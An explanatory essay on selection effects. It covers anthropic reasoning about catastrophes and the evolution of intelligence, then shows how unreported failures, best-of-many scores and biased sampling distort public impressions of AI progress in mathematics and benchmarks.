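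Although even odds seem right for a fair coin, applying the self-indication assumption to the whole universe means that anyone who gives the slightest credence to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A review of *Anthropic Bias* endorses Bostrom's objection that whether the universe is infinite is an open scientific question, which nobody should be able to settle by reasoning alone.

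The self-sampling assumption leads to the "doomsday argument", which concludes that humanity's future is probably short because we would otherwise be surprisingly early humans. The same review describes one of Bostrom's stranger cases, in which Adam and Eve resolve to have children, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer walks past their cave. Being the first two people out of billions would be a great coincidence, so Adam should apparently expect the deer.

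Bostrom's solution applies the assumption to moments of an observer's life instead of whole observers, and lets the reference class vary. This avoids the paradoxes but leaves some freedom in choosing the class. We can't measure which observers belong in a reference class the way astronomers can measure a telescope's detection limit.

### The anthropic shadow

The dispute affects estimates of how often natural disasters happen. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record makes the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are, because only survivors can consult it. The "shadow" is the set of past events we could not have observed because they would have prevented our existence.

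In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as the eruption of a supervolcano happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that there are survivors, the probability that they have a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has probability P, and humanity would survive it with probability Q. If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, the probability that survivors find the catastrophe in their past is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high as their record suggests. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

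Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares when those estimates rest mainly on Earth's own record. It adds to ordinary selection effects such as erosion, which removes old craters. The Moon keeps its craters much longer, but in 2010 researchers could not date enough of them, and most of the large ones date from a bombardment about four billion years ago. Astronomers can check impact estimates better by searching for the asteroids themselves, as Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge.

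*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the record needs no such correction, and an earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argued against making one. The calculation above assumes survival, but survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. The table shows how much this matters if Q is still 1/10 and people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. It compares the observed frequency, 1/11, with the "corrected" value, 1/2.

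| | If P = 1/11 | If P = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone survives 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 10% | 39% |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.05% |

Among survivors, a record with a single eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2 than if it is 1/11, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11. Together, these favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Thomas regards omitting the first row as a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by looking only at a test result and forgetting how common the disease is.

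Thomas also thinks the fishing net is a misleading comparison. We usually can't learn anything about a pond from the large holes in a net. But if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. The net could not have caught a small fish in either case, so this fact alone doesn't determine what we may infer.

To show that the survivors' point of view makes no difference, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. Jill studies Earth's history and estimates P in the usual way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about that history that Jill does, and also knows "I am Jack". This extra fact has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate. In terms of Bostrom's test, Jill can model the whole case without a theory of observation selection,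 just as someone on shore could have counted the drowned sailors.

This seems right for the model, which has only one Earth. In a universe with many Earths, some will have survivors whatever P is, and the two assumptions disagree. The self-sampling assumption, with a reference class of people who look back on 11 periods, uses only the second row of the table and favours 1/2 by about four to one. The self-indication assumption uses the third row and agrees with Thomas. Thomas relies on neither assumption, but holds that people in ordinary situations should match their confidence to the known chances, however many observers result, and accepts that this will be controversial.

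One way around the dispute is to look for evidence that our existence doesn't guarantee. Thomas discusses a 2005 calculation by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark about events that would sterilise a whole region of space, such as vacuum decay. If these events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one struck. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the big bang. Tegmark and Bostrom inferred, with 95% confidence, that the typical interval between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas also counts our survival as evidence and gets a minimum of 4.5 billion years, so leaving survival out lowers the minimum by less than a factor of two here.

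### Does human evolution show that AI is feasible?

Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence of this kind in a case with higher stakes. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers could probably produce it too, and before long. This assumes that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. But even if evolution produced intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them.

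The self-indication assumption leads us to reject the possibility that observers like us evolve only rarely. In a large enough universe, easy evolution produces about 10^1000 times as many of these observers as hard evolution, and this factor would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom concede that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data.

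Under the self-sampling assumption, the details of evolutionary history matter. Our existence guarantees that every step on the way to human intelligence happened at least once on Earth, but not that any step happened twice or in animals that are not our ancestors. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet our last common ancestor with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. These cases are evidence that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was not exceptionally hard.

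The intelligence of octopuses and crows is weaker evidence about the rest of the path to human-level intelligence. No other living species has reached that level, although humans may have prevented this by taking over the niche. Octopus and crow brains may also work in ways that would not scale up to human abilities. All of these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so they provide no evidence about how much luck the first nervous system needed to evolve.

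The timing of evolution is a second source of evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, all the hard locks seem to have taken about the same time, even if one would normally take 100 hours and another a million years, so we can learn little from those times about how hard each lock was. But the time left over at the end follows roughly the same distribution as the time between one hard lock and the next, so a lot of time left over suggests that there were few hard locks.

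A "hard step" in evolution is one that would normally take longer than its planet can support life. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. If evolution had needed seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The model therefore counts against dozens or hundreds of hard steps. It also makes it very unlikely that more than one occurred in the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

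Timing also provides an argument in the other direction. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve, which is close to the total time available. If it normally evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves earlier in Earth's history. There is no obvious reason for the normal time to match the lifetime of a planet, so Carter concluded that the normal time is probably much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

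Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption supports it strongly, and the self-sampling assumption perhaps moderately. They are more doubtful about a version in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, and the fastest computer of the time reached 10^16. That estimate applies only to copying evolution by brute force, which is not how developers have built today's AI systems.

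The timing evidence limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard any one of them was. If a single step, such as the evolution of the first nervous system, had odds of one in 10^1000, it would fit the timing just as well as a much easier step.

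## What does it imply for judging AI from the results that become public?

AI developers usually have records of their systems' failed attempts, which makes them easier to recover than the planets without intelligent life that Shulman and Bostrom had to reason about. But the public seldom hears of these failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI's achievements in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

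Adamczewski, Bloom and the other researchers cited below write about selection in general. None of them mentions Malmquist bias, so the comparison with astronomy is only an analogy.

### How far the analogy goes

| In a survey of stars | In the public record of AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | How capable a system is at a given task | Capability differs from task to task and has no single scale |
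| The survey's brightness limit | How impressive a result must be before anyone publishes or reports it | The threshold moves, and people decide case by case |
| Distance | How hard it is for outsiders to inspect the system | Nothing like the inverse-square law relates access to what outsiders learn |

The threshold for an AI result to make the news has risen quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that in mid-2025 the headline news was that AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By late 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems, and another gold medal would hardly be news. Anyone who judged AI's progress by comparing headlines from these two periods would be comparing samples selected by different thresholds.

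A star's distance is also unrelated to its luminosity, whereas AI companies often keep their strongest models private. A company can even withhold an impressive result, so the public record may lack some of the strongest results as well as the weak ones. For these reasons, there is no equivalent of the 1.382σ² formula. The record is still the population multiplied by each member's probability of getting into it, but applying this general rule requires knowing something about the unpublished attempts.

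### True results with an unknown success rate

Many of AI's recent results in mathematics come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is like a star that really is luminous. The theorem is true however many other problems the system failed to solve, and checking it again will not make it any less true. What the missing failures distort is the impression of how often the system succeeds. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) puts it in similar terms: the best results are an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions, but they don't show how common such results are among problems of interest. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

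In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade, and reported spending less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. If there were nine failures for every success, each solution cost up to $20,000, counting the failures.

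Reports on OpenAI's next release did include the number of problems the model was given. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

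That is a very high success rate for open research problems, but readers who saw only the 722 manuscripts would not have guessed that the model made no progress on about ten out of every eleven problems. Counting the failures also raises the estimate of computing used per success. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. That average covers only the successes. If each failure used the same amount, the total is equivalent to about 32 hours of thinking for every problem on which the model made progress.

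The 9% is still hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 were easy ones that few people had tried, and that the model solved 360 of those and 12 of the other 3,600. Its overall rate would be 9.3%, but it would have solved only one in 300 of the harder problems. A model that solved 9.3% of each group would have the same overall rate but be much better at mathematics.

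Some open problems are easy. By August 2026, AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from questions posed by the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these questions, writes in the paper with Adamczewski that many of the ones AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom makes exceptions for three famous problems and calls their solution a watershed.

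The number of successes also depends on what counts as one. OpenAI's 372 problems include some on which the model made progress without solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by then. The agent resolved nine statements, but some statements were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously settled four of them.

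A benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures is a partial check on whether OpenAI's results came mainly from easy problems. Epoch AI built it from the problems that Bloom had picked out in August 2026, before the release, as the most difficult and interesting ones still open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's release. Bloom could not have chosen the problems with those solutions in mind, so the model's successes extend to hard problems. But 17 out of 68 is not the model's success rate, because the count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of tries.

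### The best of many noisy scores

A benchmark score, unlike a checked proof, is partly luck. A model that answers 90% of all possible questions correctly may get 88% or 92% on a particular test. If ten models take the test and only the best score becomes public, that score is probably lucky and makes the winner look more capable than it is. This resembles Eddington bias, in which measurement error lifts ordinary objects over a selection cutoff.

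Suppose that the models are all equally good and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected top score depends on how many models there are:

| Number of equally able models | Expected excess of the top score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 |

The same happens, even without cheating, when one company privately tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best result. Testing the winner again on new questions corrects this, because its expected score on them is its true ability. A second test would not correct the impression left by the 722 manuscripts, because the valid proofs would still be valid and the failures would still be missing.

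In *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculated the size of this bias for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. In their extreme case, a thousand classifiers each try to predict 20 coin flips. No classifier can do better than 50% in the long run, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of them gets 18 or more right.

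In a more realistic case, a thousand independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, take a test of 3,000 items. The expected top score is 91.7%. It would be 92.9% with 1,000 items and 91.0% with 10,000, because chance matters less in a longer test.

The excess of 1.7 points matters because researchers use the top score as the standard that new methods have to meet. Møllersen and Holsbø consider a new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91%, which would normally count as a significant improvement on 90%. It has only a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score of the thousand older classifiers, so it would usually look worse than the best of them despite being more accurate.

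These figures assume that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Models built in similar ways tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and the best one gains less from luck. Møllersen and Holsbø also cite Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two well-known image collections. Accuracy dropped by around 10%, but the best methods stayed in the same order. Published scores may therefore be more reliable as a ranking than as a measure of ability.

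Proofs can have this problem too, until someone checks them properly. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. In February the company had published its attempts at ten research problems set by First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) says that one proof the company had thought likely to be correct was wrong, while at least five others had a high chance of being right. If a company publishes the proofs that look correct, some will be included by mistake, like faint stars that an instrument measured as bright.

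### Selection that hides ability, or has no fixed direction

Test designers often leave out problems that AI has already solved. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from problems that were still open in August 2026, which excluded everything AI had solved by then, including the three famous problems. Epoch AI then gave five AI systems one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. These scores are weak evidence of how the systems would do on ordinary research problems. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability even on these conjectures, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

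Sometimes even the direction of the bias is unknown. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines attempts to measure how quickly AI algorithms improve, meaning how much less data or computing a model needs each year to perform equally well. An influential estimate by Ho and colleagues in 2024 compared language models that developers had trained in different years. In Whitfill's simplified version, which considers only data, a model's error rate or "loss" L depends on the amount of training data D and the year Y:

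ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × Y − βε

Here β is the benefit of more data, and β_year is the benefit of a year's improvement in algorithms. The annual rate of progress is β_year / β. The last term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than is typical for that year. Outsiders can't observe ε.

Developers choose D after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also use more data, the analysis attributes to data some of the gain that came from algorithms, so it overestimates β and underestimates progress. But a developer with better algorithms might instead use less data because it can still beat its rivals, and then the estimate of progress will be too high.

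Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study, with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, since they depend on how much algorithms are assumed to vary.

Experiments give some evidence about which case is real. Those that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of nine, but they attribute it to the sizes of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that it could have many other causes. Malmquist bias can also change direction, where stars thin out fast enough with distance, but astronomers can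 tell from the star counts. To find the direction of the bias in AI, researchers would need experiments, or some event that changed how much data developers used without changing their algorithms.

### Choosing the tasks first

Most of these problems shrink if testers choose the tasks before the results are known and then report every attempt. This is the closest AI testing comes to a volume-limited sample, in which astronomers count everything within a fixed distance.

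First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of five AI systems on ten problems. The organisers chose the problems from submissions by mathematicians who had solved them but had not made their solutions public. Each system had one attempt per problem, with no further help, and about 30 referees were to judge the answers without knowing which system had written them. First Proof published the answers and the referees' reports, so readers can find the failures as easily as the successes.

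Reporting every attempt also means reporting each system's results separately. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that in First Proof's previous round, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade from the referees. Four systems had taken part, so this is their combined result, and any one of them may have done worse. Similarly, Epoch AI sometimes makes further attempts at its Erdős benchmark with larger budgets, and it lists any solutions separately without adding them to a model's score.

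A fixed list still reflects the choices of whoever drew it up, so the selection rule has to be public too. Seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge a heavy bias towards Bloom's favourite topics. Another of Epoch AI's benchmarks accepts only problems whose solutions a computer program can test, which Epoch AI says favours problems whose answer is a concrete object or an algorithm.

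These tests are expensive to run and therefore small. GPT-6 Astra had two successes out of 68, so its true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The tests also go out of date, because later models may learn published solutions in training. Epoch AI therefore drops the solved problems and compares all models on the rest. This is fair between models, but it leaves only problems that no attempt has solved so far, so scores on the shortened list can't be compared with scores on the original one.

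First Proof can test only publicly available models, and the model behind the 722 manuscripts was not one of them. For unreleased models, outsiders depend on what the developer reports. A count of the problems tried is a good start. If the developer also listed the problems, with the reason for choosing each and the outcome of every attempt, mathematicians could work out the success rate on the kinds of problem they care about.
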